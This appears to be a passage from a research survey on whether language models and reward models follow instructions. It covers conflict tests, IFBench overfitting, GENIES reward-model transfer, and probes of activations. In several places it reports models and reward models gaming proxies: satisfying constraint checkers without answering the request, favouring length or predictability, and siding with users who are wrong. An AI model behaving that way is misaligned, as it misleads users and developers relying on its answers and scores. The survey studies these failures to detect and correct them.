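People behaved like the models when given irrelevant prompts. When the prompt contained only a remark about Middle English, people got 79% of the inference questions right, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with the same remark, although the later study used easier sentences. Doing well with an irrelevant prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model disregards instructions, since guessing the usual task is sensible when the prompt contains no instruction. Testing for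 disregard requires a misleading prompt, which contains an instruction the model could disobey.

### What instruction tuning adds

Researchers can also take the instructions out of the training data. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of tasks and tested it on others. Each task normally came with a written definition and worked examples. In one experiment, they cut the definition down to a list of permitted answers, or removed it if the task called for free text. In another, they kept the definition but trained the model with an example that had a wrong answer.

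Models trained in these ways did almost as well as those trained on the originals. With wrong examples, this was true for up to 50 training items per task. At 200 items per task, the original examples gave slightly better results.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with random guessing on classification tasks. Before tuning, the model gave a permitted answer 27% of the time and the correct answer 12.8% of the time. Training on one item per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Choosing a permitted answer at random gives 42.6% accuracy, so learning the answer format could account for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, which learning the format alone doesn't explain.

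Each experiment left the model another source of information about the task. When Kung and Peng removed the definition, two worked examples remained in the prompt, and when they used a wrong example, the definition remained. The results also show only that a model can learn to do the task without a definition, and a model trained with one might still use it.

Testing whether a trained model follows a task definition requires changing the definition it is given. Kung and Peng did this with Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a wide variety of user requests. When they simplified the definitions, its classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. On free-text tasks, its score for overlap with a reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca did depend on the definition for those tasks.

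#### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions altogether. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\text{response}_i \mid \text{instruction}_i),$$

which makes each response more probable after its own instruction. Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction with an empty string and trained the model on 1,030 responses. This can teach a model what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which instruction.

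They then gave the model ordinary requests and had a language model compare its replies with those of a normally tuned model. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of these comparisons after training on responses alone, and 2.4% without any tuning. A model of equal quality would win 50%. The result was similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its earlier training.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to match responses to instructions during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. To check this, they measured how often

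$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction}),$$

where response′ is a good reply to some other instruction. This held in 80.4% of cases for the untuned Llama model and 77.4% for the tuned one. The topic alone would often be enough for this, since a recipe for tiramisu fits a request for tiramisu better than a reply about tax. The test therefore doesn't show that the model takes in the details of an instruction.

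Even training on narrow, unsuitable data could make a model answer general instructions. A Llama model trained only on poems won 22.9% of its comparisons, and one trained only on school maths problems won 23.7%. The maths model answered ordinary questions in normal prose but tended to add four hash signs and a number at the end, as in its training data. Training on chess games did not work, because the model replied to almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues also reached a 24.4% win rate without any training, using three handwritten rules that made long replies more likely to end, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

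These results limit what we can conclude from Kung and Peng's experiments. Even if instruction tuning teaches little more than the form of a response, the model may have already learned to use instructions before tuning. Neither study tested models above seven billion parameters, so finding out whether a current model follows instructions requires testing that model directly.

### One question, two instructions

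*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, July 2026) describes a conflict test that keeps the question the same and changes only the instruction. The standard instruction is to give the usual answer, and the conflicting instruction is to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite sentiment of a text, or give twice the answer to a maths problem.

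A test problem might be "Mia has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" Under the standard instruction, the right reply is 7. The conflicting instruction is "Let x be the correct answer. Return 2*x instead of x," which makes the right reply 14. If the model still replies 7, it has failed to follow the instruction, even though an ordinary test would mark that reply as correct.

A model that can't solve the problem would not reply 7 in either case. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only questions that the model answered correctly under the standard instruction:

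$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{questions given the usual answer under both instructions}}{\text{questions given the usual answer under the standard instruction}}.$$

If a model solves 80 of 100 problems and returns the undoubled answer for 60 of those 80, its failure rate is 75%.

The experiment covered five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with three wordings of each instruction. The table gives averages for answering multiple-choice questions about a passage and for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

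| Parameters | Passages: standard accuracy | Passages: failure rate | Reviews: standard accuracy | Reviews: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The smallest models nearly always gave the usual answer, while the largest usually followed the conflicting instruction. However, on one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model had a higher failure rate (17.7%) than the 9-billion-parameter model (5.2%), even though the larger model solved 97% of the problems under the standard instruction.

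The failure rate isn't corrected for guessing. If the conflicting instruction only confused a model and it chose at random, it would fail 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two sentiment labels. The 9-billion-parameter model's average failure rates are close to these figures, so they don't show on their own that it was following the instruction.

The model's average failure rates also hide large differences between wordings. On sentences from financial news, the average was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so the best and worst wordings must have differed by more than 80 points. A tester who used only one of them could have concluded either that the model followed instructions or that it ignored them, depending on the wording chosen.

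#### Is it disobedience or lack of skill?

A model may fail such a test because it can't do what the instruction asks. Keeping the question fixed rules out one form of this problem, an inability to answer the question, because the model has already answered it correctly. However, some correct answers may be lucky guesses, especially from the smallest models.

A model may also be able to find the answer but not transform it. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' written reasoning and asked for only the final answer, so a model had to solve the problem and double the result without writing down any steps. A tester could check for this problem by asking the model to double 7.

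In the multiple-choice task, lack of skill is a less likely explanation, because a random guess would pick a wrong option three times out of four. Under the conflicting instruction, the smallest model still chose the correct option for 69% of the passage questions, so it can't simply have been unable to find a wrong one. It may, however, have misunderstood the instruction.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) tries to separate these causes using tests in which a model receives two conflicting tasks, one of which has priority. When a response completed neither task, the researchers used the model's own statements to classify the failure. Gemma4-12B had failed to identify the tasks in 53.9% of these cases, chosen the wrong one in 6.2%, and chosen correctly but then made a mistake in 39.9%. The model therefore rarely chose the wrong task in these cases,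 but the figures leave out responses in which it completed the lower-priority task, which would be the clearest disobedience. They also depend on the model describing its own choice accurately.

### Constraints that models have not practised

A model can also appear to follow instructions because it has practised the kinds of instruction in the test. IFEval, a popular benchmark, adds constraints such as a word limit to ordinary requests, and a program checks whether the reply satisfies them. It has only 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models score above 80% on it, including some with only two billion parameters.

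Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. When they released it, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. They concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they had chosen the new constraints to be challenging, so difficulty may explain part of the low scores. The skill objection is stronger here than in the test with two instructions, because nothing shows that a model can satisfy the constraint.

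One of their training experiments gives better evidence of overfitting. They trained a model on IFEval's types of constraint but with different numbers. For example, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the same range as the test.

Training on other constraints did help. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for satisfying IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of replies. In one example of over-optimising for constraints, a prompt asked for the most profitable price for a pot of flowers and required certain words. The reply kept repeating those words in bold.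 A constraint checker can therefore reward a reply that ignores the main request.

IFBench is still in use. Artificial Analysis includes it in *All evaluations*, the company's list of benchmarks it uses to compare AI models, and Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, published a post about this use in May. Newer models have overtaken the ones scored in 2025, so those scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. A high score would also mean less now than at release, because the constraints are public and developers can train on them.

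### Planting proxies in the training data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) tests how different training methods respond to a planted proxy. In one dataset of questions about documents, the correct answers contained a date even when the question did not call for one. The researchers planted each proxy in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

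They compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse responses, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses responses marked as good or bad. They trained 162 models, using each method with nine datasets, two proxy rates and three sizes of Llama model. The table shows average accuracy on broader test data for models trained with the proxy at 10% and at 90%.

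| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: the correct reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
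| Instructions: correct replies use a vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO did better in maths. SFT did better on most of the document questions but lost 35.7 points when most of its training examples had the reply "no answer". In several cases, accuracy rose or hardly changed.

Two other instruction-following tasks provide little evidence about shortcuts. Average accuracy on them was between 0% and 13.3% at both rates, so it could not drop much even if the model relied on a shortcut.

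Stable accuracy doesn't show that a model ignored the proxy. A model could learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct, so they would not have detected this. A tester could detect it by measuring how often dates appear in answers to questions that don't call for one, and comparing that rate with the rate for a model trained without the planted dates.

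## Whether reward models score instruction following

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores each response. The language model learns to write responses that score highly. If the reward model scores length or flattery instead of whether a response follows the instruction, training pushes the language model towards that proxy. A developer who also uses the reward model for monitoring may not notice.

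In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models learn to score instruction following. They used LLaMA models from that year, mainly one with 30 billion parameters. They were concerned about tasks that people can't reliably grade, such as making major advances in AI safety research. A developer might train a reward model on easy tasks, such as writing a grocery list, and hope that its judgements carry over to the hard ones. Developers can't check this on tasks they can't reliably grade, so the researchers measured how well judgements carry over between tasks with known answers.

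They chose reward models because these are easier to train and evaluate than models that write text. To make one, they replaced LLaMA's last layer with a new, randomly initialised layer that outputs a single score *r*. For two responses to the same instruction,

$$P(\text{response 1 is better}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where σ is the function that linear probes also use to turn a sum into a probability. Clymer and colleagues define instruction following as reliably avoiding egregious violations of an instruction under any common-sense reading. Most of their test pairs therefore set a clearly suitable response against a clearly unsuitable one, and guessing gives 50%.

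### Sixty-nine distribution shifts

In each test, the reward model learns from one dataset, the source, and judges responses from another, the target. The researchers built 69 such pairs. Some are "extreme" shifts, such as from programming to US history, from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. These involve a large change in subject, difficulty or format but aren't designed to test for any particular proxy.

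The other shifts, called "probing" shifts, are conflict tests. Several check whether the reward model favours a human-like persona that repeats common misconceptions or agrees with the user. Others reverse a cue between training and test. In one, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in the test.

One test offers a reward for breaking an instruction. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids an answer in all capitals, and adds that such an answer would earn $100. "Dog" follows the instruction and "DOG" violates it. Another test asks for a wrong answer to a science question, so the correct answer violates the instruction. Misleading prompts test text-generating models in much the same way.

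ChatGPT wrote at least some of the responses in most of the datasets. When a student judged samples from seven datasets, the student's answers matched the labels 93.8% of the time on average. They matched only 61% of the time on the dataset where the task was to guess which of two online comments had received more votes.

### Elicitation and differential elicitation

A reward model might do badly on Spanish instructions because it knows little Spanish, which would reveal nothing about the concept it had learned. Clymer and colleagues therefore compare three accuracies on the target task. *S* is the accuracy after training on the source data. *T*, the "target-tuned capability", is the accuracy that the best available method reaches with training data from the target task itself. *Z* is the accuracy of a simple rule that needs no training and picks whichever response the original language model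 finds more predictable. The two measures are

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}.$$

If *S* is 0.60, *Z* is 0.50 and *T* is 0.95, elicitation is 0.60/0.95, or about 63%, and differential elicitation is 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%. Elicitation isn't corrected for guessing, so a reward model that chose at random would score 0.50/0.95, or about 53%.

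Estimating *T* is also difficult. If the target data contains a giveaway cue, training on it will make the model look more capable than it is, so Clymer and colleagues removed such cues from some datasets before measuring *T*. Training can also teach a new skill instead of revealing an existing one. A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 99% on hard ranking puzzles after training on the target data, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that it had learned a procedure for those puzzles.

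### Strong transfer and specific failures

The reward models often did very well on the extreme shifts. One trained only on Python programming problems judged US history answers with 84% accuracy, an elicitation of 87%. But results on the probing shifts contradict the idea that training on code had taught it to score instruction following in general. The table gives some results for reward models trained on a single subject.

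| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (*S*) | Predictability rule (*Z*) | Capability (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Programming | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Maths | $100 for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% |
| Pattern puzzles | Agreement with the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

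In the first four rows, the model could have learned to judge the task almost perfectly, so its low accuracy isn't due to a lack of skill.

Clymer and colleagues report that reward models trained on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100. But differential elicitation on this test was 2%, the same as random guessing, so the reward model was right about half the time rather than consistently preferring disobedience. It failed to enforce the instruction, but the result doesn't show that the money made disobedience more attractive. To show that, a tester would need to compare it with results for the same instructions without the offer.

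The wrong-answer test gives much stronger evidence of a proxy. After the same general training, differential elicitation was −9%, compared with 36% for guessing. The −9% corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 10% or less, so when the instruction asked for a wrong answer, the reward model nearly always scored the correct one higher.

The last row of the table shows that the same language model can pass or fail the probing shifts depending on its training data. After training on puzzles, the reward model resisted agreeing with the user 94.4% of the time. After the general training, it did so only about 40% of the time, judging by its differential elicitation.

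When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from this agreement test, accuracy on it rose sharply. But the reward model kept choosing shorter responses even when 10% of its training examples contradicted the length cue. Its training error had fallen almost to zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

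### Agreement with the predictability rule

Across all the target data, the reward model's choice was right 66% of the time and matched the predictability rule's choice 70% of the time. Two independent judges that were each right 66% of the time would agree on only about 55% of examples. The reward model also tended to do well on the same datasets as the rule (*r* = 0.7).

The new last layer starts out random, so nothing in the design favours predictable text. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in training would reverse the result. The difficulty of the examples alone does not explain the shared mistakes, because *T* was close to 100% for most targets and had almost no correlation with accuracy.

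The simplest remaining explanation is that the reward model learned predictability as a proxy. There are more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so good responses tend to be more predictable. Predictability alone was enough to pick the better response 78% of the time in the training data for the extreme shifts and 67% of the time in the training data for the probing shifts.

If this explanation were right, reward models should share more mistakes with the rule when the rule works better on their training data. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (*r* = 0.2). They then trained reward models on data where the rule was usually wrong. A model that had learned predictability as a cue should favour unpredictable text, and so do badly where the rule does well. They found no correlation. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because many of these datasets were narrow and repeated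 the same words, and those words may have been an easier cue.

Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features that were common in the language model's pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. These features would correlate with predictability without the reward model measuring predictability itself. Clymer and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation weak.

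### Seven ways to train the reward model

The researchers then selected 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and compared seven methods. Ordinary fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The best method took the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses in 48 of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It then scored new responses by how closely their activations aligned with that difference.

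Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) also subtracts averages but uses the activations of whole layers. Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA) follows each response with a question about whether it obeyed the instruction, adds "yes" or "no", and compares the activations. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses the same pairs without labels. Prompt tuning learns an extra piece of input and leaves the model unchanged.

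| Method | Differential elicitation | Accuracy when trained and tested on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 12% | 86% |
| LAT, better of two prompts | 9% | 84% |
| CRA | 9% | 85% |
| CCS | 4% | 53% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4% | 94% |
| Examples in the prompt | 1% | 61% |
| Prompt tuning | −1% | 84% |
| Random guessing | −1% | 50% |

A method that matched *T* on every shift would score about 48%, so the best method closed only a quarter of the gap. On 6 of the 15 shifts, the difference of means did about as well as guessing or worse. Ordinary fine-tuning scored only 4%, although it had the highest accuracy on familiar data.

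The difference of means averaged 12% on the 15 shifts and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%, but the advantage is less certain than these scores suggest. Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them. The two methods tied at an average of 7% over the extreme shifts, and averaged 14% and 9% over the probing shifts. The individual results for the 15 shifts also average about 15% and 8%, rather than 12% and 4%.

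More than half of that difference comes from the shift from short to long responses, where the difference of means scored 63% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0%. But guessing scores 52% there, because the predictability rule is almost always wrong. The difference of means had mostly stopped choosing the shorter response, without becoming much better at recognising the right one. CCS matched ordinary fine-tuning for a similar reason. Its accuracy was close to that of guessing, and guessing raises differential elicitation wherever the rule does worse than chance.

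Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that results for reward models may not apply to models that write text. Good average performance is not enough when a reward model is used to train another model, because the second model can learn to exploit wrong scores. People can judge every task in the benchmark, so a reward model could succeed by imitating human judgement. A method that works here may therefore fail on tasks beyond human ability.

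### Length and format in later reward models

Counting features in ordinary responses is a poor way to find out whether a reward model depends on them, because a longer answer, for example, may also be a better one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead varied one feature at a time. A language model rewrote a response to add length, a list, jargon, vagueness or flattery, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so both versions had been rewritten.

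The researchers tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges, with 100 questions per feature. They measured how often a model scored the altered version higher and how often its choice differed from the majority choice of three people. The second measure shows whether people shared the model's preference. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement rate across all features and models was 39.4%.

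The training data partly explains the models' preferences. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, a much smaller imbalance than the models' preference. Further training on pairs in which the altered version was labelled as worse reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%.

Some reward models favour long answers, while some newer ones favour short ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer of about 184 words with correct answers of about 171 and 477 words. A model that scores correctness should choose either correct answer over the wrong one equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, barely beat guessing when the correct answer was short but did well when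 it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues reduced this fault by projecting a length direction out of the activations. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a standard test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In most of its tasks, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

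According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the link between length and score is legitimate, because longer responses can contain more information. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a language model to exploit a reward model's preference for either length or agreement increased both in the model's responses.

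### Agreement with the user

To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model judged correctly. They then added the user's suggested answer to the question and measured how often the model favored that answer.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
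| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The ideal figures are 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B switched away from the correct answer 16% of the time even when the user had endorsed it, so the added text alone disturbed its scores and may also explain some of its agreement with wrong users. The added text alone can't explain much of AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong users, because that model almost never switched away from a correct answer the user supported but agreed with wrong users on more than half the questions.

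Projecting out a direction did not solve this problem. Whenever it reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused some other loss. Fein and colleagues conclude that the model's activations mix agreement with useful information.

The problem also appears in free-form responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 responses that accept a user's misconception and 64 that correct it, then compared their average scores. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for a significant portion of prompts. Written principles don't reliably prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between responses under guidelines that explicitly discouraged flattery, but a reward model fitted to its choices still gave flattery a positive weight. The researchers therefore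 also fitted a version that could not give positive weights to undesirable behaviours.

### Whether the 2023 result still holds

Current reward models still often score something other than what their developers intend. The specific failures are less certain to persist, because none of these later studies repeats the GENIES tests. A reward model from 2026 might pass the wrong-answer test, and the six added examples showed that data contradicting a cue can make a large difference.

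The closest recent test is *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 842 instructions, with an average of about five requirements each, and several responses to each instruction. All the responses to an instruction came from the same language model, which limits differences in style. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. Two people checked each comparison and removed pairs that differed noticeably in style or writing quality.

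Wen and colleagues report a Kendall correlation, which is 1 if a judge orders every pair correctly and 0 if its order is no better than random. Ignoring ties, a correlation of τ means the judge orders a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly. In the table, the judges either checked each requirement on a list or compared whole responses without a list, which is the only method reward models can use.

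| Judge | With a checklist | Without a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | not applicable | 0.124 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B reward model | not applicable | 0.133 |

The best reward model scored 0.133, meaning it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. That model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues also tested and describe as the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time. A high position on a general benchmark therefore gives little assurance that a reward model can rank responses by how well they follow instructions.

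However, the low score doesn't show that these models learned the wrong concept, because some of the requirements are hard to check and nobody measured how well the reward models could do after training on this task. In GENIES, *T* provides that measurement. The 70-billion-parameter reward model did better than a general Llama model of the same size. Gemini-3-Flash did far better than either, so a more capable language model judge can recognise much of what the reward models miss.

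Newer evidence also bears on why the GENIES reward models agreed so often with the predictability rule. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Gemma tended to score words about relationships higher, such as "love", while models built on Llama tended to score words about achievement and independence higher, such as "freedom". The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

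When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference between Gemma and Llama shrank, but it disappeared only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. The GENIES reward models were trained on only 650 examples, so it is plausible that the original language model strongly influenced them. But scoring one-word answers about values is very different from judging whether a response follows an instruction, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect was caused by predictability itself or by features correlated with it.

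Fein and colleagues measured a similar-looking quantity, the correlation between a response's score and how predictable the response is to a particular language model. The average strength was only about 0.1, although it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. But they first subtracted how predictable the response was to other language models, which isolates one model's style and removes the general predictability that the GENIES rule uses. The small correlations are therefore not evidence against the 2023 result.

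Replacing the reward model with a constraint-checking program introduces another proxy, as Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiment showed. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that leading models can also satisfy IFBench's constraints without answering the request. To correct this, the paper adjusts the program's reward according to how probable the response is given the prompt. The score then depends partly on predictability again, so a developer would need to test it with instructions whose right response is unlikely, such as requests for wrong answers.

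## Whether instruction following has one internal representation

In the GENIES tests, reward models trained on one subject often judged other subjects well but still failed when an instruction asked for a wrong answer. A similar question is whether language models that write text have a general concept of following instructions. If a model did, one signal in its activations might show whether a response obeys its instruction, whatever the instruction is. A probe trained on word limits should then also work on requests for a polite tone.

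This prediction can fail even for a model that follows instructions very well. Counting words and keeping a polite tone require different computations, and the model could check each requirement separately without producing a common signal. A common signal might also appear only under certain prompts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that prompts affected how well truth probes transferred between tasks. A probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred weakly to factual statements, but its average AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompt instructed the model to assess whether statements were true.

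The prediction can also come true for a model that lacks the concept. In GENIES, the more predictable response was often the better one, so in many tasks a signal for predictable text could be mistaken for the concept.

### Five instructions and a hundred tasks

*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) tests whether a model's activations before it begins responding can predict whether it will follow an instruction. The researchers wrote 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers, and combined each with five types of instruction: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, include placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. Four chat models responded, and a program checked whether they had complied. The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations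 to predict the outcome.

Every instruction type came with the same tasks, so a probe could not use the task to identify the instruction. It could still detect the instruction type itself, and success rates varied greatly between types. Llama-2-13B included the required keywords in 87% of its responses, but avoided the forbidden ones in only 28% and ended with the right phrase in 17%. A rule that ranked prompts only by their type's success rate would therefore have a high AUROC. The table compares this rule with the probes.

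| Model | Probe on unseen tasks | Rule that knows only the type | Probe on unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The rule's scores are calculated from the success rates that Heo and colleagues report, using a single AUROC across all five types. If the researchers scored their probes the same way, no probe did better than the rule. For a type absent from its training data, the rule would give every prompt the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5, and the probes did little better than that on such types.

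We would expect this pattern if the probes had learned the instruction type as a proxy for success. It could also arise if each type had a real success signal of its own, pointing in a different direction, which is closer to Heo and colleagues' explanation. Calculating AUROC within each type, on unseen tasks, would help to distinguish the two explanations. A probe that recognised only the type would score 0.5, as would a tumour model that recognised only MSI if every tumour tested had MSI.

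Training on more instruction types did not help. With 23 types and 20 tasks for each, the same kind of probe had an average AUROC between 0.44 and 0.57 on unseen categories. Results for single categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but some depend on very few examples. The 0.94 was for Mistral on punctuation, where the model succeeded only 6% of the time.

Heo and colleagues also changed the prompts to find out what the probe's direction represents. They made the task more familiar, made the instruction easier, or rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, and measured how closely the change in activations aligned with the direction. The change from rephrasing aligned most closely, which suggests that the direction depends on wording. But this test used only two Llama models and 20 prompts, all of which told the model to avoid certain keywords. Rephrasing may also have changed how often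 the models succeeded, in which case activations should have shifted along the direction even if it represents success.

### Nine tasks with matched right and wrong responses

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, designed their experiment so that knowing the type of instruction would not help predict whether a response followed it. Their nine tasks covered character count, word count, JSON (a data format), including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality. They collected responses from four language models and existing text collections, then paired each prompt with equal numbers of right and wrong responses. The wrong ones were correct responses to a different version of the same task. For example, a 20-word sentence was right for a prompt that asked for 20 words and wrong for one that asked for five.

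They ran these pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained probes on the activations. A specialist probe was trained on one task, and a general probe on all nine. Averaged over layers, positions and kinds of probe, the specialist probes' accuracy was about 76% for Llama, 75% for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, and the general probe's was 72%, 68% and 63%. These averages include positions before the response, where every probe performed at chance, so they understate the probes' accuracy once the response had begun.

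Rocchetti and Ferrara take the gap between specialist and general probes as evidence against a universal mechanism. But a specialist probe could beat a general one even if a shared signal existed, because it can combine that signal with details of its own task. A general probe with thousands of weights could also do well without a shared signal, by combining nine unrelated ones.

Testing a specialist probe on other tasks is more informative. Transfer was mostly weak, with some exceptions. Llama's topic probe, for example, was right 78% to 87% of the time on sentiment and word exclusion. The information also appeared at different layers for different tasks. Probes for counting, JSON and word exclusion exceeded 90% accuracy within the first layers, while those for topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality peaked later.

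The researchers then used iterative nullspace projection to remove the information that one task's probe relied on, and measured how much worse another task's probe became:

$$\text{normalised accuracy drop} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - 0.5}.$$

Suppose a topic probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when sentiment information is removed, and guessing would give 50%. The normalised drop is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5, so the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. A fall from 60% to 55% also gives 0.5, so small random changes in accuracy affect the normalised drop much more for weak probes.

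Most drops were small, and the large ones often went in one direction only. Removing the general probe's information hardly affected most specialist probes. If all the tasks had depended on one shared signal that the general probe had found, removing it should have harmed all of the specialist probes.

Rocchetti and Ferrara call these dependencies causal, but the experiment changed only what a probe could read. Because the responses were fixed in advance, the experiment could not show whether a model uses the information to follow instructions. The formula also doesn't correct for the number of directions removed. A task whose information takes more rounds to remove may therefore damage other probes more, which could explain some of the one-way results.

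#### Signals without an instruction

A signal for following instructions should be weak when there is no instruction to follow. Rocchetti and Ferrara tested this by measuring the size of activations along the probes' directions on open-ended text such as "What a beautiful". In Qwen, the signal was often stronger for this text than for prompts with instructions, including along the directions for character count, word inclusion and JSON. In Gemma, it was about as strong for several tasks. These directions therefore seem to carry general features of language.

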